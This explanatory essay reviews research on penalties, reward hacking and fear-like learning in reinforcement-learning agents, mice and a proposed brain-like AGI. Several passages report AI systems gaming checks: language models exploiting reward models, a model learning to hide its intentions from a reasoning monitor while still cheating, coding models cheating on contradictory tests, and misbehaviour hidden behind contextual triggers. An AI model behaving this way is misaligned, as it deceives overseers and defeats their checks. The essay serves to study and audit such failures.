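Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for clinical counselling this way in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

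They then tried a method called Dynalize, in which another language model reads 32 replies every five training steps and can write a new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to favour. Each penalized pattern in a reply lowers its reward by 0.5. "Okay" openings spread just as before until a penalty named them. Suppose such an opening adds 0.3 to the score. The new penalty turns this gain into a loss of 0.2, but another stock opening with the same effect still gains 0.3 until it has its own penalty. Dynalize wrote 20 penalties for the counselling task. Rare patterns soon vanished, while the most common ones persisted at low rates.

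The penalties changed more than the wording of the counselling model's replies. By the end of training, the model scored 3.80 on a separate benchmark of therapy conversations, compared with 3.37 for a model trained without penalties. Its replies averaged fewer than two of the listed patterns, compared with more than four for the other model. The benchmark is the better evidence, because a count of listed patterns would miss any new ones the model had picked up.

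In another type of experiment, a penalty moved the problem to a different part of the network. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies fine-tuning that shifts a model's internal activity along a direction linked to safety. Penalising this shift in chosen layers nearly eliminated it there in both models tested. In the larger model, the shift in later layers also shrank, from −15.91 to −0.09, but in the smaller one it stayed at about −3. When the researchers penalised only two of the smaller model's layers, the average shift in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large. All of these runs would have looked successful if only the penalised layers had been measured.

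Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can also teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

### Measuring the harm instead of the alarm

A designer should tie the penalty as closely as possible to the harm itself. The robot in the stairwell, for example, would find it harder to escape a penalty based on its position than one based on a switch in its side. But training software can learn about the world only through sensors and records, and an agent can sometimes alter these, as in the bucket example. Leike and colleagues discuss giving an agent several sources of information about its reward, so that it can detect and discard a corrupted one. For the robot, a ceiling camera could check the position sensor, though this helps only if the robot can't fool both in the same way.

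Designers also add small rewards and penalties along the way to make a task easier to learn, and these create loopholes too. In a boat race built by Leike and colleagues, an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Agents learned to move back and forth over one arrow, earning 3 points every two steps without completing a lap.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

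F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, moving from a tile with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 3 earns 3 points, and moving back loses them. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. The shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

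For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't deter anything. Suppose the tile at the edge of the stairwell has a potential of −5, the tiles around it have 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving onto the edge gives a shaping reward of −4.5. Moving off it on the next step gives 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel. If the short cut past the stairwell was the best route before shaping, it still is. The boat also gains nothing from shaping when it completes a lap, so it needs an ordinary reward for laps. Potential-based shaping is suitable for hints about where to go, but the penalty for a fall has to be separate from it.

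### Separate signals and held-out audits

Recording harm separately from reward, as in a constrained Markov decision process, also lets the designer inspect the harm count directly. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Fixed rules check each action and directly penalise violations, such as a command that deletes files. The task reward stays separate, and the algorithm rescales the two signals independently before combining them so that neither dominates.

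On a benchmark of real computer commands, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent had not simply become passive. The number of harmful actions per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. With so few successes, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty would interfere with competent work.

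The harm penalty that Li and Shi describe as impossible to game can count only the actions that the rules recognise. An agent that destroyed files in some unlisted way would still have a low count. They recommend penalising specific actions that a program can check, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. The credit could also be gamed, because a robot that earned a point for every check of the stairwell might spend the day checking it.

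The designer also needs a measure that plays no part in training. Leike and colleagues gave each of their tasks a hidden score for what they wanted, such as the number of plants actually watered, and this exposed the bucket trick. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does the same for programming, training models with an evaluator they can fool and using a strict one only for auditing. If a model passed 80% of its tasks under the first and 50% under the second, the 30-point gap would indicate how much of its apparent success was false.

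Another kind of audit uses tasks that no honest agent can pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) evaluates models on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests, so a high score can't be mistaken for skill. The researchers first trained some models to follow a set of values, then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. The values training did not prevent these models from cheating in the audit.

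An audit loses its value if developers train on it, because the agent can then learn to game the audit too. Repeatedly choosing the model that does best on it has a similar but milder effect. Leike and colleagues also point out that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. According to the title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide bad behaviour behind "contextual triggers", so an audit that never includes the trigger will miss that behaviour.

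Someone could review a random sample of the robot's camera footage each week and compare the falls with the sensor's log. If the footage shows three falls and the log shows none, the robot isn't being penalized for those falls, and raising the penalty would achieve nothing. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide a similar check on Composer, because they complain when it fails. That works for faults that users notice, but a subtle bug may go unreported for months.

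### Do animals silence their own alarms?

People can reduce their fear of a danger without reducing the danger itself. A nervous passenger who has a drink before take-off feels calmer, but the flight is no safer. Clinicians call such precautions "safety behaviours". Mowrer's two-factor theory predicts them, because anything that lowers fear should be rewarding, whether or not it prevents harm.

Animals have a safeguard that the agent in the tomato garden lacks. If a rat's response turned off the warning tone but not the shock, the shock would still hurt, and the rat could learn that the response had not made it safe. The agent under the bucket gets no such correction, because the dry plants affect it only through what it sees. The safeguard is weaker when harm is rare or delayed. For example, a driver who turns up the radio to drown out a grinding brake may have no trouble for weeks.

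When an agent games a penalty, it does real harm without triggering the penalty. Many safety behaviours in anxious people differ from this kind of specification gaming because the person was in little danger to begin with and had no good reason to be afraid.

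## Adding a separate fear system, and comparing agents with animals

Mice learn about threats partly through dopamine neurons whose activity doesn't track reward value. Most reinforcement-learning agents have no separate system for threats, because a collision and a missed reward lower the same value estimate. Several researchers have given agents a second learner that deals only with danger, and they report safer behaviour. But the new agent usually differs in other ways too. It may receive a larger penalty for harm, or start with knowledge of the danger that the ordinary agent has to learn. If one of those differences made the agent safer, a designer could get the same result without a second learner.

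### Mice and agents in the same maze

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with simulated agents in a maze with a predator. The real maze was a hexagonal arena about 2.75 metres across, with obstacles to hide behind. Thirsty mice crossed it to get water while a robot hunted them. The robot drove to the place where it had last detected the mouse or, if it had lost the mouse, to a random spot outside its view. A mouse that came within 27.5 cm of the robot got a blast of air.

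The simulation copied the layout, the relative speeds and the limited view. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal uncaught and -1 for being caught. Most of the results come from TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans three steps ahead. Each step represents a quarter of a second. The modified agent in the table has two changes meant to make it more cautious.

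| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal uncaught | 86% | about 80% | not reported |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% | not reported |
| Trips that mostly followed a wall | about 70% | 0% | not reported |
| Trips with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per trip | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

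The standard agent succeeded nearly as often as the mice, but it went almost straight to the goal. The mice often paused at the entrance or behind an obstacle when they couldn't see the robot. They learned to avoid the robot after a single air blast, whereas the agents needed several. Agents trained with two other algorithms, DQN and SAC, also ended up taking direct routes without waiting.

Han and colleagues also gave the task to ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with a picture of the maze and a neutral description. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously, but it headed into the maze without waiting. They ran only a few trials because of the expense.

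### Whether the agents lacked self-preservation

Han and colleagues conclude that the agents have no instinct for self-preservation and risk "death" for small gains in efficiency. But whether a risk is reckless depends on how bad capture is, and the researchers made the penalty for capture equal to the reward for reaching the goal because they considered both the water and the air blast mild.

Suppose capture ends the trip, and the agent can take a risky route of 7 steps or a safe route of 14. The discount factor was 0.995, so the seven extra steps reduce the value of the goal by 1 − 0.995⁷, or about 3.4%. Capture turns a reward of 1 into a loss of 1, a difference of 2, so the short route is better if its risk of capture is below 3.4%/2, or 1.7%. The table gives this threshold for different penalties and for a discount factor of 0.99, another common choice.

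| Penalty for capture | Acceptable extra risk, discount 0.99 | Acceptable extra risk, discount 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.034 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |

Under the original reward, even a perfect agent should accept some danger to save two seconds. If that is too much danger, the designer should change the penalty.

The reward doesn't explain all of the agents' risk-taking, though. The agents failed on about 20% of trips and the mice on 14%. If every failure was a capture, the agents' reward averaged 0.995⁷ × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 0.58, per trip. Under the same reward, the mice's slower trips would have averaged 0.995¹⁴ × (0.86 − 0.14), or about 0.67. Unless the simulated maze was harder than the real one, the agents took more risk than their reward justified and probably failed to learn a better available policy.

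Han and colleagues suggest that agents take such risks because nothing that happens to them is permanent, but the air blast didn't kill the mice either. The mice probably had much of their caution before the experiment, since they kept to the walls even after they had mastered the task.

### The two changes that slowed the agents down

The first change affects the replay of stored experiences. Han and colleagues multiplied the negative reward by 200 whenever the agent replayed a capture, which they describe as inspired by trauma. Since capture was the only event with a negative reward, this amounts to raising the penalty from 1 to 200. Smaller factors had little effect on behaviour, and larger ones slowed training without much further benefit. They also varied the share of bad experiences in each batch and found that one half worked best early in training, but their longer experiments relied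 mainly on the larger penalty.

With this change alone, the agent used a wider range of paths and followed walls more, but it still didn't wait at the entrance. The second change lowers the value of any state in which the agent's possible actions have very different values:

target = r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α Var(Q(s′, ·))]

Here Q(s′, a′) is the value of the agent's chosen action in the next state, and Var is the variance over 400 sampled actions and five value networks. The weight α was 0.1 or 0.2. Suppose half the actions at a doorway are worth 0.9 and the other half lead to capture, worth −1. The variance is about 0.9, so with α at 0.1 the doorway's value falls by only 0.09. If capture is worth −200, the variance is about 10,000. Han and colleagues capped the variance at 1,000, so the doorway's value would fall by 100, even though the agent could always choose a safe action there.

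The variance penalty therefore becomes much stronger when the penalty for capture is large. It also combines two kinds of uncertainty, because the variance is high both when the choice of action matters and when the five networks disagree. Either could be a reason to wait somewhere less risky.

SMiRL, an earlier method meant to make agents seek predictable situations, did not make them wait. Han and colleagues think it failed because it penalises all surprises, including a sudden escape from danger. But the formula printed in their paper has the wrong sign and would reward surprise. If their code has the same error, the test provides little evidence about whether avoiding surprise leads to waiting.

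The modified agent waited about as often as the mice and took about as long. The rise in overlap from 20.9% to 86.1% is weaker evidence of mouse-like caution, because overlap measures only whether the agents and the mice visited the same places. An agent that wandered over the whole arena would score at least 77%. The data for the modified agent also came from two agents with different variance penalties, which may have widened the area covered. Training was unstable, and the researchers selected the best version of each agent. They call the method a proof of concept.

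Neither change adds a separate fear system, since the agent still learns one set of values from one reward. To measure how much the larger penalty contributed, someone could train the standard agent with ordinary replay and capture penalties from 1 to 200. Another agent should have the variance penalty but lose only 1 for capture. Both tests need to measure captures as well as waiting, because an agent can wait as mice do and still get caught.

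### MaxPain and the worst case

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) introduced MaxPain, an early algorithm with separate learners for reward and punishment. They start their argument with Q-learning, which values each state by the best action available there. A Q-learning agent can treat a tile beside a stairwell as perfectly good, because the best action there is to move on safely.

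MaxPain splits the reward into its positive and negative parts. One learner predicts the best future reward, and the other predicts the worst future punishment:

Q⁺(s, a) ← r⁺ + γ⁺ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻(s, a) ← r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

The agent then scales the two predictions and combines them to choose an action.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach its dock in two moves over the tile beside the stairwell, or in four moves by a detour. The dock is worth 10, a fall is worth −10, and the robot's moves never go wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning gives the first move a value of 9 on the short route and 7.29 on the detour. Raising the penalty for a fall changes neither number, because the best action never leads to a fall.

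The punishment learner assumes that the robot will make the most harmful move at every step. If its discount factor is 0.5, it values the first move of the short route at −5, since the robot could fall on its next move, and the first move of the detour at −1.25, since the robot would have to turn back before it could fall. MaxPain adds the reward and punishment predictions, which gives 4 for the short route and 6.04 for the detour, so it takes the detour. Without the lower discount factor, the punishment learner would predict nearly as much punishment in the rest of the building as at the edge.

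This is an advantage over a larger penalty, but it comes from considering worse actions, which a single learner can also do. β-pessimistic Q-learning, an older method, mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. Such an agent is the right control for MaxPain, because if it explores as safely as MaxPain does, separate learners aren't necessary.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and on a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report that MaxPain explored much more safely early in training.

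*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) compared later versions of MaxPain with single-reward agents in three simulated robot mazes. The robot earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 0.5 for a collision. DQN, which assumes the best next action when estimating value, had the most collisions. Soft Q-learning also used a single reward but, in this test, averaged over the next actions. It had far fewer collisions than DQN, although it took longer paths than the agents with separate learners. This suggests that much of the gain in safety can come from not assuming the best next action.

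An earlier two-learner version of MaxPain reduced collisions quickly at first, but its collision rate varied widely in the hardest maze. Wang and Uchibe's new version lets each learner influence the other during training. It learned slightly more slowly but had a more consistent collision rate. Part of the improvement may come from tuning, because Wang and Uchibe searched for the best settings for their own method but took the baselines' settings from earlier work.

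The two-learner agents also had separate replay buffers for reward and punishment, an idea from *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024). In Wang and Uchibe's grid-world tests, separate buffers improved learning about punishment. A fair single-learner control would therefore need a similar share of dangerous experiences, as well as collision penalties larger than 0.5.

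### The Pavlovian avoidance model

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, changed how much influence fear has as the agent learns. Their agent has an instrumental learner, which predicts the total reward from each action, and a Pavlovian learner, which predicts only the punishment to expect in each state. A prediction of punishment strengthens a fixed set of withdrawal actions. The agent combines the two with a weight, ω:

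strength of action = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × Pavlovian bias

Suppose the instrumental learner favours going forward by 2 points, while the Pavlovian learner favours withdrawing by 3. With ω at 0.1, going forward has a strength of 1.8 and withdrawing has 0.3. With ω at 0.5, the strengths are 1.0 and 1.5, so the agent is more likely to withdraw. The preference switches to withdrawing when ω rises above 0.4.

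In the flexible version of the model, ω depends on uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, and ω is this average multiplied by a constant κ and capped at 1. If κ is 2, ω is 0.8 when the average error is 0.4 and falls to 0.2 when the average error drops to 0.1. Fear therefore has the most influence when the agent predicts poorly. Only the size of an error matters, so an unexpected reward also increases fear's influence.

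Mahajan and colleagues first tested the model in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each painful tile. One move in ten went in the wrong direction. They measured total pain and total steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Weight on fear | Pain during learning | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | More than at 0.5 | Fewest of the fixed weights |
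| Fixed at 0.5 | Least of the fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | Poor, because the agent lost track of the goal | Most |
| Flexible, settling at 0.42 | Almost as low as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

The flexible weight started at zero, so the agent became cautious only after its first prediction errors. Random moves kept causing these errors, so the weight didn't fall back to zero.

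The comparison gives the flexible agent an advantage. The researchers searched for the best κ and update speed for each maze, judging them by the same balance of pain and steps, but tested only three fixed weights, none between 0.1 and 0.5. They claim only that some flexible setting can ease the trade-off. An equally careful search for the best fixed weight would show how much the flexibility adds.

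Other simulations better support letting fear's influence change. When the researchers moved the goal halfway through training, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 stuck more rigidly to its old behaviour. In another maze, agents started in a painful place and could stay still. Those with a fixed weight often failed to leave, even though staying prolonged the pain. The flexible agent overcame its fear response and reached the goal. Mahajan and colleagues compare the stuck agents to rats that freeze instead of learning to avoid a shock.

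The T-maze simulation shows another disadvantage of a fixed weight. The agent could take a smaller reward on the left or cross painful tiles to reach a larger one on the right. Going right was slightly better overall, counting the pain. Without fear, the agent chose each side about equally often, and a stronger fixed fear made it favour the left. The researchers describe this as useful because later rewards can't erase the memory of punishment. But it also makes the agent avoid the better option, as measured by the reward its designer chose. A designer who thinks the larger reward isn't worth the pain could instead set a larger penalty for the painful tiles.

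### What the second learner adds

One of the paper's reviewers raised the same objection about the first simulation, expecting an ordinary Q-learner with larger punishments to produce the same results. In their published reply, Mahajan and colleagues accept this possibility and say they do not claim a separate fear system is necessary. They point out that researchers know which brain circuits support Pavlovian fear but have not reliably found one that scales punishments. This supports including a fear system in a model of the brain, but not necessarily in a robot.

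Larger penalties can make a single learner safer. Massiani and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues found it in simulation.

Another reviewer pointed out that the agent starts with prior knowledge. The researchers had already trained it in the same maze, from random starting points and with punishments only, to decide which actions count as withdrawal. They compare this to evolution, but someone building a robot would have to count the harm done in this earlier training.

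Four agents would help separate the explanations:

1. An ordinary learner with the original penalty.
2. An ordinary learner, trained with a range of larger penalties.
3. An ordinary learner that starts with the pre-trained withdrawal actions as its preferences.
4. An agent with both learners, but without any pre-training to choose the withdrawal actions.

If the second agent receives as little pain as the full model in the same number of steps, the larger penalty is enough to explain the result. If the third agent does, prior knowledge is enough. If only the fourth does, the separate learner is probably responsible. Testing a fifth agent with both larger penalties and pre-training would show whether those two changes work only in combination.

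A separate learner may still have a practical advantage, because the agent can change ω at once, without relearning its predictions of reward or punishment. When the penalty changes, an ordinary learner has to update many values before it behaves differently. Testing this advantage would require changing, partway through a task, how cautious the agents should be. The fear model in the intrinsic-fear algorithm also learns separately, but its output goes into the agent's ordinary values, so changing the weight on fear would require some relearning.

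Mahajan's doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), which includes the avoidance model, notes that Pavlovian biases can lead to poor decisions. It also proposes a way for the dopamine system to combine several learned values optimally, which would keep the values separate without always favouring withdrawal.

### Testing the model with virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their fear in this way. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers met jellyfish of four colours and had to touch each one or pull their hand away. For two of the colours, the right response prevented an electric shock 80% of the time. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the person did during the first half of the 240 trials. After that, the right response worked for these colours too.

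If uncertainty strengthens fear, people should withdraw too often early on and less so later. Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of this kind. The researchers say these measures were noisy, partly because they couldn't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random try.

They then fitted four models to the data. The table shows how well each model predicted data left out of the fit, with lower scores being better. Each row adds to or changes the model above it.

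| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from shocks | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a constant preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With a fixed Pavlovian bias as well | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With a flexible Pavlovian bias instead | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

A constant preference, usually for touching, made the biggest difference to the fit. A fixed fear bias added little, but a flexible one improved the fit to choices by another 84 points. This is some evidence that the influence of fear changed during the experiment, but weaker evidence that uncertainty caused the change. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so fear could also have faded with practice. The researchers suggest adding jellyfish that become less predictable to separate the two explanations. If uncertainty is responsible, people should become more inclined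 to withdraw from those jellyfish despite their practice.

### Fear learned from examples

An agent could also learn what to fear from examples, as a child learns from a parent's warning. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues tried this in a simulated street. The agent had to follow a pavement to a goal using only a camera view. Stepping into the road ended the episode but carried no penalty.

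Before training, the researchers showed a memory network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of an agent doing something else. During training, the network compared the agent's last three views with these examples. If the estimated probability of danger was above a threshold, the agent received a penalty proportional to that estimate. An estimate of 0.7, for instance, would trigger a penalty at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.60 but not at 0.95. The table shows averages over five runs, with episodes limited to 150 steps.

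| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

Fear made the episodes longer at the two lower thresholds, but none of the agents learned to do the task. Earlier methods that started from a good policy had an average reward of 0.769. Longer episodes don't show that an agent has learned to travel safely, because an agent could get the longest possible episode by standing in a corner for 150 steps. The effect of the threshold was also unclear, since Sanchez and colleagues expected the lowest threshold to produce the longest episodes, but the middle one did.

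The agent that feared single images received a small penalty all the time, so it did better by ending the episode early, like the robot that throws itself down the stairs.

These results can't show a benefit from a separate fear system because the ordinary agent received no penalty for entering the road. A better comparison would give it a fixed penalty for doing so. The fearful agents also had labelled examples of danger, which might let them learn about the danger without entering the road. A test of that advantage could count road entries in the first episodes and include another agent trained on shuffled labels. If that agent did as well, the fearful agents would not be using what the examples show about danger.

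### Fear-regularised driving

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, report much better results with a system called SAGE. It predicts what will happen over the next few moments and calculates a fear score from the predicted risk of a safety violation and the uncertainty of the prediction. When the score is too high, an expert (a person, a set of rules or another trained policy) takes over.

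The expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, which falls as the system's recent predictions get worse. Hu and colleagues call this measure of prediction error curiosity. For example, if the predicted risk is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.4 and both count equally, fear is 0.5. On a familiar road where the threshold is 0.6, the car keeps control. If poor predictions have lowered the threshold to 0.4, the expert takes over. The car then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be better than its own.

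Fear also affects ordinary training. A Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty on fear when average fear exceeds a limit. A safety violation ends the predicted future with a large negative value. Hu and colleagues set the size of that value using a bound like the one Thomas and colleagues derived.

The tests of SAGE used traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. In the adversarial version, other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. The results are for 100 scenes kept out of training. FNI-RL is an earlier driving method that also predicts danger but has no expert to take over.

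| Method | Success, normal traffic | Collisions, normal traffic | Success, adversarial traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

In adversarial traffic, SAGE's average speed was only about 5% lower than SAC's, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still. FNI-RL's results suggest that predicting danger can help without an expert, although FNI-RL also differs from SAC in other ways.

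The penalty probably explains part of the difference between SAGE and SAC. The driving reward counts forward progress and subtracts 1 for a collision but 10 for leaving the road. If progress is measured in metres, a collision cancels the reward for one metre of driving, apart from any future progress it prevents. SAGE adds a large negative value for any violation. SAC should therefore be tested with the same value for a collision before anyone attributes the difference to fear.

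The expert also gives SAGE prior knowledge. In one simulation, Hu and colleagues switched the cars to a new route after 1,000 episodes. SAGE recovered faster than SAC and FNI-RL, but only SAGE had help from an expert policy that had already trained on the new route.

Hu and colleagues then tested SAGE on a small wheeled robot in four indoor courses, two with moving obstacles. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, while SAC reached it in 47. HG-DAgger, which also learns from an expert's corrections but has no fear score, succeeded in 70. A conventional route planner succeeded in all 40 trials with fixed obstacles but only 18 of the 40 with moving ones.

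HG-DAgger's result suggests that expert help can account for much of the improvement over SAC. But expert help can't account for everything the SAGE robot learned. On one course, the expert stopped abruptly whenever an obstacle cut in front. After nine rounds of driving and further training, the robot had learned to pass behind the obstacle instead.

Hu and colleagues could test whether the fear score matters by training another robot whose expert takes over at random or whenever an obstacle comes within a fixed distance. The robot would need the same expert, number of takeovers, amount of practice and collision penalty as SAGE. If the distance rule worked as well as SAGE, a distance sensor could replace the fear score. Testing SAGE without the expert would show how much the fear score can do on its own.

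## Choosing innate aversions for a brain-like AGI

A designer can penalize a driving agent for collisions because a collision is easy to detect. Defining penalties is harder for an agent that forms its own concepts as it learns, since the designer can't know in advance what those concepts will be or where the agent will store them. The same problem applies to genes. They can make a mouse run from a dark shape that expands overhead, but they can't specify a fear of job interviews or unpaid bills, and people still learn to dread both.

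### A learner with a built-in teacher

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes studies this problem in what he calls brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual work people can do, and a brain-like one would learn by the same principles as the human brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes describes these principles as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. The agent would learn a model of the world and plan with it, and its programmers would have to write the reward function.

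Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless at first and improve only with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes fix most of what it does. It supplies rewards and other training signals, and it triggers some reflexes directly, such as the mouse's escape from the dark shape.

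The steering subsystem also has its own senses. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the superior colliculus detects movement, faces and threats before the visual cortex has finished processing a scene. Byrnes argues that this second visual system is necessary because each animal's cortex learns its own way of representing birds, so genes can't connect a reflex to the right cells there.

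None of this lets the steering subsystem recognise an unpaid bill. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this problem with "Thought Assessors", learned circuits that predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another how rewarding the current thought is. Suppose a child flinches whenever a balloon bursts. The assessor for flinching receives signals from many learned concepts, and it strengthens its connections to those that help it predict a flinch. Eventually it responds to a pin near a balloon, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of pins or balloons.

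Some findings fit this theory. Asterisk reports that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put most species-specific detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Neither finding shows that the cortex starts out blank or that Thought Assessors exist. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and other researchers compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained.

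### Whether anyone will build one

Many AI researchers doubt that AGI will resemble a brain. In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that simple, general methods with enough computing power and data beat hand-crafted designs. The architecture of large language models owes little to neuroscience. According to an essay in Asterisk, many researchers think these models may store enough knowledge to work without continual learning or a built-in model of the world. The essay acknowledges that if they are right, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety.

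Byrnes replies that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. He also argued that the models of the time couldn't found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. An example like that can quickly become outdated, and a limitation of one kind of AI doesn't show that a brain-like kind would overcome it. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later.

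### PVLV: one system for the reward, another for the cue

Byrnes took several ideas about dopamine from the PVLV ("primary value, learned value") model. *PVLV* (2007), by O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, proposed the model as an alternative to temporal-difference learning, in which prediction errors pass value back step by step from a reward to the cue that predicts it. Temporal-difference learning works best when the same events always come between the cue and the reward. But a dog learns that a jingling leash means a walk even if its owner sometimes stops to check e-mail first.

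PVLV replaces the chain with two learning systems. The primary value system uses the usual prediction error to learn to predict the food, so the dopamine burst when the food arrives shrinks. This can't explain why dopamine neurons also start to respond to the bell, because no food arrives when the bell rings.

The learned value system gives the bell its value. After each reward, it changes the weight of the connection from the bell by

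ε(r − LV)x

Here r is the reward, ε is the learning rate, LV is the system's current estimate and x is the strength of the signal from the bell. The system learns only when a reward is present or expected. Otherwise it would also learn when the bell starts and there is no food, and the bell would lose the value it had gained.

Suppose the food is worth 1, both systems have a learning rate of 0.2, and the bell is still ringing when the food arrives.

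| Trial | Dopamine signal at the bell | Dopamine signal at the food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

For a while the dopamine neurons respond to both events, as they do in real recordings. The table leaves out a slower learner that gradually cancels the response to a familiar bell. Without this learner, the bell would keep strengthening the same actions long after the animal had learned them.

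*Timing and expectation of reward* (Vitay and Hamker, 2014) criticised how early versions of PVLV handled time. In those versions, the expectation of food ramped up from the start of the bell, but the model didn't explain how the ramp could adjust to different delays. The later version places the timing signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but the modellers still supply it themselves.

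### Separate pathways for reward and harm

The 2007 model dealt mainly with rewards. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, added separate pathways for harm. They assign learned value to the amygdala and primary value to the ventral striatum. Within each pathway, some cells represent evidence that a particular outcome is coming and others represent evidence that it isn't. When a tone comes before a shock, the model works roughly as follows:

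1. The shock excites the lateral habenula, which makes most dopamine neurons pause.
2. The pause trains the amygdala to associate the tone with the shock, and trains the ventral striatum to expect the shock at a particular time.
3. The next time the tone sounds, the ventral striatum excites the habenula, so dopamine neurons now pause at the tone as well.
4. When the shock arrives, the expectation partly cancels the habenula's response to it.
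5. If no shock arrives, the expectation quietens the habenula and dopamine rises slightly.

The habenula also responds when an expected reward fails to arrive. The model therefore keeps the signals for shock, nausea and missing food separate until they reach the habenula, where they all become the same kind of negative signal.

The pathways for reward and harm work differently. Fully expected food eventually produces almost no dopamine response, but a fully expected shock still causes a pause in dopamine firing. The model reproduces this by limiting how much of the shock an expectation can cancel. If the limit were 80%, a shock of size 1 would always leave a signal of at least 0.2. Mollick and colleagues think this is useful because an animal should keep trying to avoid a harm even when it knows the harm is coming.

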